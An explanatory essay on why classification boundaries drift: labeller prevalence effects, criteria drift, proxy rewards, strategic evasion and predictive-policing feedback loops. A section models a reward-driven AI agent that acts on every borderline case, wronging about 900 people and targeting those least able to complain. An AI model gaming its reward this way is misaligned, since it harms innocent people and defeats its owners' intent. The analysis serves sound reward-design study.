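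The third study is the most useful for anyone who manages labellers. The researchers asked one group to do their best to answer the same way if a dot came up again. They gave another group the same instruction and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. The coefficient for the shift, relative to a group whose mix of dots stayed the same, was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. Asking for consistency didn't help, and adding the bonus reduced the shift but left most of it in place.

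For the sixth study, Levari and colleagues blended computer-generated faces into a 60-step scale, based on which faces earlier raters had found most and least threatening. As threatening faces became rare, students began to call faces threatening that they had previously judged harmless. In the seventh study, students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected short proposals for experiments on people. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. Students rejected more of these ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

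The participants were small groups of students at one university, making quick decisions in a single session. The shift affected only cases near the boundary, so nobody began to call very purple dots blue. Whether a purplish dot is blue has no correct answer, so the experiments show that people became inconsistent, but not that their later answers were worse. Levari and colleagues point out that some categories ought to move. For example, a shopper who can't find yellow bananas should accept speckled ones. But a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

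### A queue that the system has already cleaned

Levari and colleagues suggest that people who reduce a problem may fail to notice their progress because they judge each new case against the improved background they created. The same could happen with an automated system that depends on human labels. As the system gets better at removing clear violations, its labellers see fewer of them and may more readily count borderline posts as violations. A model trained on the new labels would then act against posts that the old model left alone.

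Suppose a team labels 1,000 posts a week. At first, 300 are clear violations, 200 are borderline and 500 are innocent, and the team counts a quarter of the borderline posts as violations. It records 350 violations, one in seven of them borderline. The system then improves and removes most clear violations before the team sees them, so the team's 1,000 posts now include 60 clear violations, 200 borderline posts and 740 innocent ones. The team would record 110 violations under its old standard. If scarcity leads it to count 60% of the borderline posts, it records 180, and two-thirds of them are borderline.

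Clear violations have fallen by 80%, but the team's figures show a fall of only about 50%. A manager who saw only those figures might well decide that the system was not strict enough.

Real queues differ from this one in ways that could matter. Platforms often send reviewers the posts with borderline classifier scores, so a reviewer may see few clear cases of either kind. Judging by Meta's prevalence figures, someone who labelled a random sample of Instagram posts for nudity would find a true case about once in a thousand, far below the 4% to 6% that Levari and colleagues tested.

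### Judging a case by its neighbours

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), explain that under this theory people judge a case by its place among other recent cases, and that this place has two parts. The first is the case's position in the range between the lowest and highest recent cases. The second is its rank, or the share of recent cases that fall below it. The judgement combines the two:

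*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

Here *R* is the position in the range and *F* is the rank, both from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight on the range. Suppose *R* and *F* count equally, the colour scale runs from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue), and a person says "blue" whenever *J* is above 0.50.

A slightly purple dot at 45 lies 45% of the way up the range. While colours are spread evenly, 45% of the dots fall below it, so *J* is 0.45 and the person says "not blue". When blue dots become rare, 94% of the dots come from the purple half. A very blue dot still appears now and then, so the range is the same and *R* remains 0.45. But nine-tenths of the purple dots fall below 45, so *F* rises to 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85. *J* is now 0.65, and the person calls the same dot blue. The boundary has moved from 50 to about 35.

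The person follows the same rule throughout, calling anything above the halfway mark blue. This would explain why warning people or asking them to be consistent has so little effect, since they may believe they already are consistent. An unchanged rule fits less well with the effect of the bonus, which suggests people have some control over the shift.

The theory also predicts a smaller shift if the few remaining blue dots are bluer than any before, because the range stretches at that end and the dot at 45 sits lower within it. In the example, if the top of the scale moved from 100 to 150, *R* would fall to 0.30 and *J* to 0.57. At 300, *J* would be just under 0.50 and the dot would no longer count as blue. According to Albrecht and Spektor's summary, Levari tested this in 2022 by extending the range of the rare category while making its members scarcer, and the shift shrank or disappeared.

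That is good evidence that relative position matters, but it fits more than one theory. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two further experiments that reproduced the colour shift. Range-frequency theory could predict the shift's size and timing, but so could a rival theory in which people keep adjusting a cut-off. The mixture of colours also affected how similar the colours seemed to people who rated similarity without sorting them. Scarcity may therefore change how borderline cases look as well as what people decide to call them.

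*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* found smaller shifts in older people than in younger ones, for both colours and ethical judgements, perhaps partly because older people tended to repeat their previous answers. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2026), Ammalainen and Eppinger describe earlier work in which people who saw fewer overweight bodies began to judge some average ones overweight. Albrecht and Spektor note that this kind of shift seems to depend on whose bodies people are judging, which suggests that social expectations matter as well as the recent mix of bodies. A team's labels may therefore depend on who is in it, even when everyone sees the same queue.

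### When rarity makes people stricter

Before 2018, most research on rare targets had found the opposite effect. People who search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, for example, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. In some experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made the targets rarer and changed nothing else.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. The true average is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. But the direction of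 the shift was very consistent, and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

Feedback explains much of the conflict between the two lines of research. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked 51 online participants to judge whether dots were blue in two series of 600. In each, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. The researchers defined correct answers by the midpoint of the colour scale and, in one series, told people after each answer whether they were right. After the drop, people called more dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the 2018 study, but fewer when they did, sometimes rejecting even the bluest ones.

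A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with one exception. People who did the series with feedback first did not widen the category after the feedback stopped.

Lyu and colleagues think that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, so they may suspect that they have become too strict and try to correct for it. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms because most dots aren't blue, so people become more careful about saying "blue".

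Two of Levari's results count against the first half of this explanation, which competes with range-frequency theory. People shifted even when they knew that blue dots would become rarer, which gave them little reason to worry about saying "blue" less often. The shift was also smaller when the remaining blue dots were made bluer, though this would not change how often people said "blue". The two processes could still operate together.

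Removing feedback doesn't always widen a category. In studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people looking for road hazards or abnormal blood cells became stricter with feedback but did not shift reliably in either direction without it. Lyu and colleagues cite the same pattern among fingerprint examiners. Categories seem to widen most reliably when people sort single items along a smooth scale, and less reliably when they search for something or use a professional skill.

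The study closest to labelling data for AI also points to a weak effect. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed more than 300,000 decisions by 803 people on an app where users label medical images and compete for prizes. They judged whether skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, in blocks of 80 images of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas. With feedback, people were clearly stricter about calling an image melanoma in the blocks with fewer melanomas. Without feedback they were slightly more lenient in those blocks, but the difference could easily have been chance. A weaker effect is not surprising, because the difference between 50% and 20% is much smaller than a drop to 6%, and prevalence did not change within a block.

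Wolfe also found that after a block with feedback and few melanomas, people were less ready to report melanoma in the next block, and after one with feedback and many melanomas they were more ready. The length of the break between blocks made no significant difference, even when it lasted until the next day. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next one. Labellers who practise on a set in which half the posts are violations, and learn the right answers as they go, may therefore start their real work too ready to flag.

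Lyu and colleagues remark that if perfect feedback were available, nobody would need to do the task. People who label data for AI usually lack such feedback, because the system needs their labels precisely where it has no answer. They may learn of a wrongful removal weeks later through a successful appeal, or of a miss through a public scandal. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback that came only at the end of a block, but all their data on this came from one publication. Nobody can yet say in which direction such occasional feedback shifts a labeller's standard.

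### Criteria that change during grading

People revise their criteria when they see kinds of cases they had not imagined, as well as when cases become rare. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues noticed this while testing a tool that helps developers check the output of language models (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). Nine professionals used the tool on a program that picked out the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. They wrote or chose criteria for a good output, graded some outputs as good or bad, and received automatic checks that matched their grades as closely as possible.

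The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but often discovered their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Relaxing this rule narrowed the category of bad outputs, whereas adding a criterion widens it.

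Not all of this is drift in the strict sense, because a person who rewrites the rule after seeing an unexpected case has changed it deliberately. But the earlier grades remain in the data unless someone revises them, and a model trained on all the grades learns a mixture of two standards. One participant instead gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, in order to match earlier grades, which kept the labels consistent with a standard the participant no longer held.

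The earlier study had no comparison group, and nine people doing one task are too few to show how common the phenomenon is. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) later looked for it in two other fields, nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts and lay users wrote criteria for judging answers, first from the question alone and then after seeing a model's answers. Five language models did the same. The criteria again changed between the stages. After seeing the answers, both people and models wrote criteria about features the answers happened to contain, but only the people also added criteria in response to errors or gaps. A language model that revises its own criteria in this way could end up treating a common flaw as normal.

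### Whether machines shift in the same way

Between training runs, an ordinary classifier cannot respond to rarity as Levari's students did, because it scores each post separately and keeps no record of earlier posts. Rarity in the training data can still shift the classifier's boundary, but usually in the opposite direction, so that it flags fewer borderline posts.

If one in ten violations and one in ten innocent posts look ambiguous, a training set with 500 of each contains 50 ambiguous violations and 50 ambiguous innocent posts. A model makes 50 mistakes whether it calls all the ambiguous posts violations or all of them innocent. With 60 violations and 940 innocent posts, the ambiguous group contains 6 violations and 94 innocent posts, so calling them all innocent causes 6 mistakes, while calling them all violations causes 94. A model that minimises mistakes will therefore assign ambiguous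 cases to the more common class. It will miss more of the rare class, but its flags will usually be right. The developer can counteract this by giving misses more weight, though in this example a miss would have to count about 16 times as much as a wrong flag before the model flagged the ambiguous posts.

Albrecht and Spektor looked for the human effect in a very small recurrent network, which carries information from one input to the next. The inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, and higher numbers were more likely to belong to the target class. The network trained on 500 evenly spread examples, then on 500 of which only a tenth came from the upper half. On a test set where high numbers were equally rare, its recall for the rare class was 0.61 and its precision was 0.99. A widened category would have produced high recall and low precision, so they concluded that the network favoured the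 common class.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a boundary that had not moved could have produced nearly the same recall. The researchers assigned the training labels partly at random near the midpoint, so about 7% of inputs from the lower half received the rare label. If the test labels were assigned the same way, a boundary exactly at the midpoint would have a recall of only about 0.60, since many cases with the rare label would lie below it. This would explain why the rare class made up 161 of the 999 test cases when only about 100 should have come from the upper half. The same boundary would have a precision of about 0.93 rather than 0.99, so a small shift towards the common class is possible, but not a large one.

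The comparison with people is also uneven. The network learned from correct labels, much like people who receive feedback, and those people become stricter too. The network differs only from people who judge without feedback. Albrecht and Spektor caution that a more complex model might behave differently.

Language models are a better place to look for the human effect because they can judge many cases in a single input, where the earlier ones remain available. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small open models to identify the harmful sentences in numbered lists, varying the harmful share from 5% to 50%. As the share rose, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences, but at the highest share they became worse at recognising harmless ones. These changes suggest that the models became more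 likely to label a sentence harmful when harm was common, whereas people without feedback become more likely to do so when harm is rare.

When Meta's LLaMA-3 judged sentences one at a time, it flagged 71% of a collection in which 38% were hate speech. When it judged them in lists, the number it flagged was much closer to the true number, although it often chose the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the model infers from a list roughly how many harmful sentences to expect. But recall also fell when they added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, so another possible explanation is that the model missed more harmful sentences because the lists were longer.

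These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. The experiment also didn't test whether a model changed its judgment of the same sentence. A direct counterpart to Levari's study would show a current model the same borderline cases twice, once among many clear violations and once among few, and compare the answers.

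In Jordan's 2026 experiment on refusals, refusing one extreme question made Claude Opus 5 more likely to answer a borderline one, but made Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to. Although the experiment did not vary prevalence, it gives a reason to expect mixed results.

For now, rarity could widen an AI system's target category mainly through human labels. In experiments, people who judged without feedback widened a category as its members became rarer, though less reliably in skilled work than with coloured dots. A model trained on their labels should learn the wider category, but this is an inference from how classifiers learn, and none of these studies tested it. Human labels will also matter less as language models take over labelling, as Meta plans. If those models behave like the ones Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested, a system that succeeds in removing its target would tend to narrow the category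 instead.

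## What happens when a system is rewarded for acting against a category

A category's boundary can also move because a system, or the team that runs it, gains something by acting. Companies count removed accounts and blocked scams, and developers train AI agents by scoring what they do. Any such count or score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner wants. The number of removed accounts, for example, stands in for platform safety, and the two usually rise together until someone starts trying to raise the count.

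### When a proxy becomes the aim

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, usually shortened to "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. The two that matter most for a category's boundary are that the measure may fail in unfamiliar cases and that opponents may adapt to it.

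Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure in unfamiliar cases "extremal" Goodhart. Suppose a platform has data on accounts that send up to 50 messages a day, and the share of scammers among them rises steadily, from 10% at 10 messages to 50% at 50. A simple model would extend that straight line and predict that 90% of accounts sending 90 messages are scammers. If the true share levels off at 60%, then 40% of those accounts are innocent, not the 10% the model predicts. A better model might have predicted the levelling off. But no model of low-volume accounts would help with accounts that send thousands of messages a day, because many of those belong to newspapers and train operators, which send messages for different reasons. Meta first said it suspended the No Kings account for unusually high activity, which would fit this pattern.

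A system that sorts whatever arrives will occasionally come across such accounts. If its reward depends on how many accounts it removes, it has a reason to search for these ones, because they have the highest scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

The amount of harm depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the measure and the goal. Roughly, if very large gaps are not rare enough, the highest scores increasingly come from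 errors in the measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect, which can occur when an owner pays someone else to improve the proxy. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. An agent rewarded for each threat it finds could likewise provoke people into making threats. Even without provoking anyone, it can do plenty of damage just by choosing which cases to act on.

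### A reward that makes wrong actions pay

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each confirmed threat and loses 1 point for each complaint that a reviewer upholds. The owner may think this is balanced. The agent has already dealt with the obvious threats, and 1,000 borderline cases remain, each with a 10% chance of being a threat. Only 1 wrong action in 20 leads to an upheld complaint, because few of the people wronged complain and win. The average value of acting on one of these cases is

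0.10 × 1 − 0.90 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.10 − 0.045 = +0.055

Leaving a case alone earns nothing, so the agent acts on all 1,000. It finds about 100 threats and wrongs about 900 people. About 45 of them win their complaints, and the agent loses a point for each, so it finishes about 55 points ahead. If it had lost a point for every mistake, it would have finished about 800 points behind.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that a case is a threat, *q* the share of wrong actions that lead to an upheld complaint, and *L* the points lost for each one. Acting pays when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *qL*, or

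*p* > *qL* / (1 + *qL*)

This is the earlier formula for the threshold, except that it counts only the part of a wrong flag's cost that the agent bears. Here the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The owner never chose that number and may not know it exists.

Several changes to the reward would stop the agent from acting on the borderline cases.

| Change | Average value of acting on a borderline case | Chance of a threat above which acting pays |
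|---|---|---|
| None | +0.055 | 4.8% |
| An upheld complaint costs 3 points | −0.035 | 13% |
| 1 wrong action in 5 leads to an upheld complaint | −0.080 | 17% |
| Every action costs an extra 0.06 points | −0.005 | 10.5% |
| Auditors replace complaints: they check 1 action in 50 at random, and each mistake they find costs 50 points | −0.800 | 50% |

The higher penalty is the easiest change to make, and anything above about 2.2 points is enough. But it works only while people keep making complaints that are upheld. If the company moves its complaint form to a page that few people find, and only 1 wrong action in 50 then leads to an upheld complaint, acting is worth +0.046 even with the 3-point penalty. The agent goes back to acting on all 1,000 cases, although the rule, the reward and the model haven't changed. A charge for every action has a different weakness, since it applies to correct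 actions as well as wrong ones.

The random audit is better because its penalty doesn't depend on whether the people wronged can defend themselves. Under the original reward, the agent needs less evidence to act against people who are less able to do so. If 1 in 5 wronged business customers gets a complaint upheld, the agent needs a 17% chance of a threat before acting against a business. If only 1 in 100 wronged teenagers gets a complaint upheld, a 1% chance is enough to act against a teenager.

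Audits still depend on the auditors' standards, and rewards for confirmed threats depend on the reviewers who confirm them. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1 innocent case in 10, an agent that acts only on innocent people earns an average of 0.10 points per case and loses 0.05, so it gains points by acting even where there are no threats.

A reward can also narrow a category. An agent rewarded for precision does best by acting only on the few cases it is certain about.

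All these figures assume an agent that knows the probabilities and pursues its reward consistently. Training only pushes an agent in that direction. One that has also learned to avoid harming people might leave many of the 900 alone, as might a team of employees with the same targets.

### Paying for the result instead

An owner who distrusts counts of actions might instead reward the result those actions should produce, because a count can rise without the result improving. In December 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it deliberately extended the policy to vaccine misinformation in general. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski et al., 2023) found that Facebook did remove some antivaccine content, so a count of removals would have suggested progress, but overall engagement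 with such content did not fall. Facebook also removed some provaccine content, and the antivaccine content became more misinformative.

Rewarding the result avoids this problem but changes the category from false claims to statements that reduce vaccination. Whether a statement belongs in the new category depends on its effect on readers, so true statements can be included.

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimates how much the two categories differ. It treats a headline's impact as a combination of how persuasive it was and how many people saw it.

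VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They reported their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing the post. A single piece of misinformation lowered it by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the other experiment, 10,122 Americans went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful.

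Only suggested harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines did more damage on average, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for suggested harm. Whether the headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one also made no significant difference.

Allen and colleagues then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. The links received 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Those that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of these views, or 0.3%. A single *Chicago Tribune* story received 54.9 million. Its headline reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine and that the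 US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating why.

CIDRAP's *Study*, a news summary from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the estimated effects per user. Flagged misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points, and unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. As a rough check on the smaller figure, 8.7 million views spread over Facebook's 233 million US users come to 0.037 each, and 0.037 × 1.5 is about 0.056. The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without any of this content.

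The total is uncertain. The survey measured people's stated intentions after they saw one headline, and adding up those effects over many views assumes that they accumulate and last. The study also covered only links, not videos, photos or text posts, so it could have missed a good deal. Flagged items had few views partly because Facebook reduced their reach, so the ratio of 46 doesn't show that acting against false claims was pointless. Some of the unflagged content may also have been false.

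A system told to remove false vaccine claims would leave the *Tribune* story alone, because the doctor had died and the CDC was investigating. If the system were told to reduce vaccine hesitancy instead, that story would be the most valuable target on the platform. By the study's estimates, removing all the flagged misinformation would achieve about 2% of the possible gain (0.05 of 2.33 points). The other 98% would come from removing content that fact-checkers had not flagged, much of it accurate. Once the study accounted for how harmful a headline made the vaccine seem, knowing whether the headline was false added little to predictions of its effect, so a model trained on measured effects might barely learn to tell true headlines from false ones.

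The second instruction would make no exception for a regulator's accurate warning about a side effect. The category would also change with the public mood. A headline that worried nobody in January could fall into it in March because readers had become more nervous, even though the headline and the instruction were the same.

An outcome can also have causes that nobody measured. *Misinformed about misinformation* points out that traditional media, party politics and existing loyalties shape political behaviour, which makes the effect of online misinformation hard to isolate. Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) describes a case in Iran, where methanol had sickened almost 6,000 people and killed some 800 by May 2020. News reports blamed rumours that alcohol protected against COVID-19, but later research suggested that most of the victims had been drinking bootleg alcohol for pleasure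 or escape. A system rewarded for reducing poisonings might have spent months removing rumours when the larger problem was the supply of bootleg alcohol.

Allen and colleagues called the balance between free expression and preventing harm a "normative question with no straightforward solution", according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). They did not propose a system that removes whatever lowers vaccination.

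### Whether a misleading truth is misinformation

A consensus statement by the American Psychological Association uses the *Tribune* story as a prime example of misinformation, according to Pulitzer Center. The association accepts that the story was factual and made clear that nobody had established a link to the vaccine, but objects to the headline, which was all that many people on social media would have seen. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, doesn't think calling the story misinformation is useful and dislikes the urge to "sweep up everything into this term".

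Advocates of a broad definition argue that a narrow one misses most of what misleads people. One 2020 study found that clearly fabricated news made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. Yet a fifth of Americans refused a COVID-19 vaccine, as Allen and Rand note in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*. They argue that if misinformation means anything that leaves people misinformed, it is common and has large effects. In *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention*, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024) also include content that contains some facts but is otherwise manipulative. Kate Starbird, who studies election rumours at the University of Washington, goes further, arguing that disinformation is a strategy that may consist of selectively amplifying true stories.

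Critics of the broad definition worry about who will apply it. A fact-checker can point to a false sentence, but calling an accurate headline misleading requires judging what readers will conclude from it. Allen and Rand concede that research on misleading but true content is more open to charges of bias. Even whether a claim is false can be hard to settle. A US National Academies committee's first working definition of misinformation about science was information that counters the scientific consensus. Its chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged that this raised questions about when a consensus exists and when people may legitimately dissent from it. The committee later changed the definition.

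Allen and Rand suggest making the judgement less subjective by testing how content changes people's beliefs. This is much better than testing whether it changes their behaviour. If a headline leads readers to think that vaccines often kill healthy people, it has misinformed them. If an accurate warning leads some readers to decline a vaccine, they may be better informed than before. A test of beliefs would flag only the headline, while a test of vaccine hesitancy would flag both. But a test of beliefs works only where people agree on the right answer, which is possible for the rate of deaths after vaccination and much harder for most political claims.

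Another suggestion is to let the public judge. In her doctoral thesis, Allen (2024) found that politically balanced groups of ordinary people showed promise as fact-checkers. She also found that volunteers on Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, were more likely to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically, so the crowd would have to be chosen carefully.

The broad definition seems right for researchers who want to know why people hold false beliefs. It is a poor basis for automatic removal, because the system would have to guess what impression a story leaves on readers, and outsiders could not easily check its guesses. Allen and Rand mostly recommend milder measures, such as more careful headlines and notes that add context, which removes some of the disagreement. Some remains because they also suggest ranking content by quality, which could reduce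 the reach of accurate stories without removing any.

Experts disagree about what counts as misinformation. In a 2023 survey of 150 of them, more than half agreed or tended to agree that clickbait headlines qualify, but a large minority did not. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook thinks the real problem is that people assume they share a definition when they don't. An owner who tells a system to counter misinformation and rewards it for doing so may be making the same assumption.

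### When the targets adapt

Spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour once they learn how a system recognises them. The theory of strategic classification deals with this problem. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, aiming to classify people correctly by their original features. Contestant, who knows how the classifier works, can then alter some of his features to get a better result, and does so only if that result is worth more to him than what he gives up to make the change. For example, if a school admitted children partly by the number of books in their homes, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

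Some changes hurt a spammer more than others. Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can easily make a message longer, but removing the web link or phone number defeats its purpose. A classifier that allowed for these differences outperformed a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little. The researchers simulated the adaptation, using penalties for each change that they admit were rather arbitrary, so the result shows that the method can work but not how much real spammers would adapt.

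The simplest defence is to widen the boundary by as much as people can shift their scores. For example, a system might give 1,000 people suspicion scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with each score equal to the percentage chance that the person belongs to the target category. The system flags everyone at 50 or above. People then learn to lower their visible scores by up to 20 points, and everyone who can escape a flag this way does so. The owner responds by lowering the threshold to 30.

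| | Members flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people who change their behaviour to avoid a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 50, nobody adapts | 375 | 125 | 0 |
| Threshold 50, people adapt | 255 | 45 | 80 |
| Threshold 30, people adapt | 375 | 125 | 120 |

At the old threshold, everyone with an original score between 50 and 70 gets below it, including 120 members of the category. At the new threshold, none of them can get low enough, and the system again flags exactly the people it flagged at the start. The owner is no worse off, but 120 innocent people with original scores between 30 and 50, whom the system used to leave alone, must now work to look less suspicious. Any who don't know this will be flagged, and if none of them know, false positives rise from 125 to 245.

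Milli, Miller and colleagues call this cost the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). They write about loans, where people want the classifier to accept them, so a higher bar for acceptance corresponds to a wider target category here. The social burden is the average cost a deserving person would have to bear to get the right decision. In the example, if each point of the score costs the same to remove, the burden on an innocent person rises from about 4 points to about 11 when the threshold drops from 50 to 30.

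Milli and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under fairly general assumptions, chiefly that a better standing is always harder to reach. As the institution raises its bar, its accuracy against people who adapt rises to a peak and then falls, while the social burden never falls. So if the institution starts from the bar that would be best if nobody adapted, any gain in accuracy makes honest people worse off.

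The burden is also uneven. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming that every point is equally hard to gain, they calculated that each increase in the score a lender requires would widen the gap in burden between the two groups. The calculation uses real scores but doesn't show that any lender had raised its requirement. The gap can grow even between groups with identical scores if one finds it harder to change them. If each change is twice as hard for one group, its burden is always twice as large, so the difference grows whenever the required score rises.

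Owners still have reason to account for evasion. Milli and colleagues recommend a bar between the one that is best when people don't adapt and the one that is most accurate when they do, depending on how much each error matters. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets the owner control this trade-off. Since people take time to learn how a classifier works, Milli and colleagues also suggest raising the bar gradually. A category that gradually widens for this reason would look to an outsider much like one that was drifting.

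### Telling a response from an error

Running a fixed set of old cases through the system would show that its boundary had widened, but not why. Evidence of the cause has to come from the people or posts near the boundary.

If people are evading the category, cases should cluster just outside the old boundary, and the cluster should appear after people learned where the boundary was. In the example above, 200 people who originally scored between 50 and 70 would suddenly score below 50. Rewarding a system for wrong actions produces no such cluster, because the people affected have not changed anything.

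Comparing newly flagged posts with the old spam may also help, because some features are harder for spammers to change than others. If the new posts have the same links and phone numbers but are longer or use different words, their authors have probably disguised them. If they share only easily changed features with the old spam, such as length, the system has more likely begun to flag innocent posts. This test is less useful against opponents with the resources to change everything, such as a government's propaganda agency.

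Independent reviewers can also label a random sample of the newly flagged cases. In the example, 60% of the people whose scores fell below the old threshold belong to the category, compared with 40% of those whose scores were already between 30 and 50. Real differences may be just as small, so the sample would have to be fairly large.

Both causes can operate at once. An owner may lower a threshold because of real evasion and also reward the team for the extra flags, which gives the team a reason to keep the threshold low after the evasion stops. Anthropic's June 2026 classifier for Fable 5 was clearly a response to a real bypass, but it may not have needed to flag as many harmless coding requests as it did.

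Theory offers limited help in deciding how far to widen a boundary. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, but proved that in general even a nearly optimal boundary is computationally hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal boundary is hard to find, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. An owner will therefore often have to find a boundary by trial, for example by restoring the narrower one for a small random share of cases and seeing whether the evaders come back.

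## How predictive policing and suspect lists confirm themselves

A system that searches for its targets tends to find them where it has already looked. The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Officers act on the forecasts and record what they find, and the software uses those records to make its next forecasts, creating a feedback loop.

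### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the share of red balls represents the current estimate of A's share of the crime. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer learns nothing that day about the other area.

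The model favors the police in one respect by assuming that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at the true local rate, without looking harder in one place than in another. The system succeeds if each area's share of the patrols ends up matching its share of the crime.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls should settle at one half, but it settles at a random value instead. This value follows a beta distribution, which covers shares from 0 to 1 and has the starting numbers of red and black balls as its two parameters. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 10 of each, the final share will usually be between 29% and 71%. If it starts with 30 red and 10 black, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, the final share of red averages 75%, no matter how many years of data follow. An area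 with a few lucky early finds gets more visits, which produce more finds, and nothing in the process corrects the estimate.

If a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share instead falls towards zero. The two colours grow like savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest, and the account with the higher rate eventually holds almost all the money.

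But "eventually" can be a very long time. When the number of black balls has grown by a factor of *k*, the number of red balls has grown by a factor of roughly *k* to the power 10/11. If the urn starts with 10 of each, black balls will typically outnumber red ones two to one only after they have multiplied by 2 to the power 11, or 2,048. That takes about 30,000 discovered crimes, and one officer making one visit a day would need nearly 800 years to find them.

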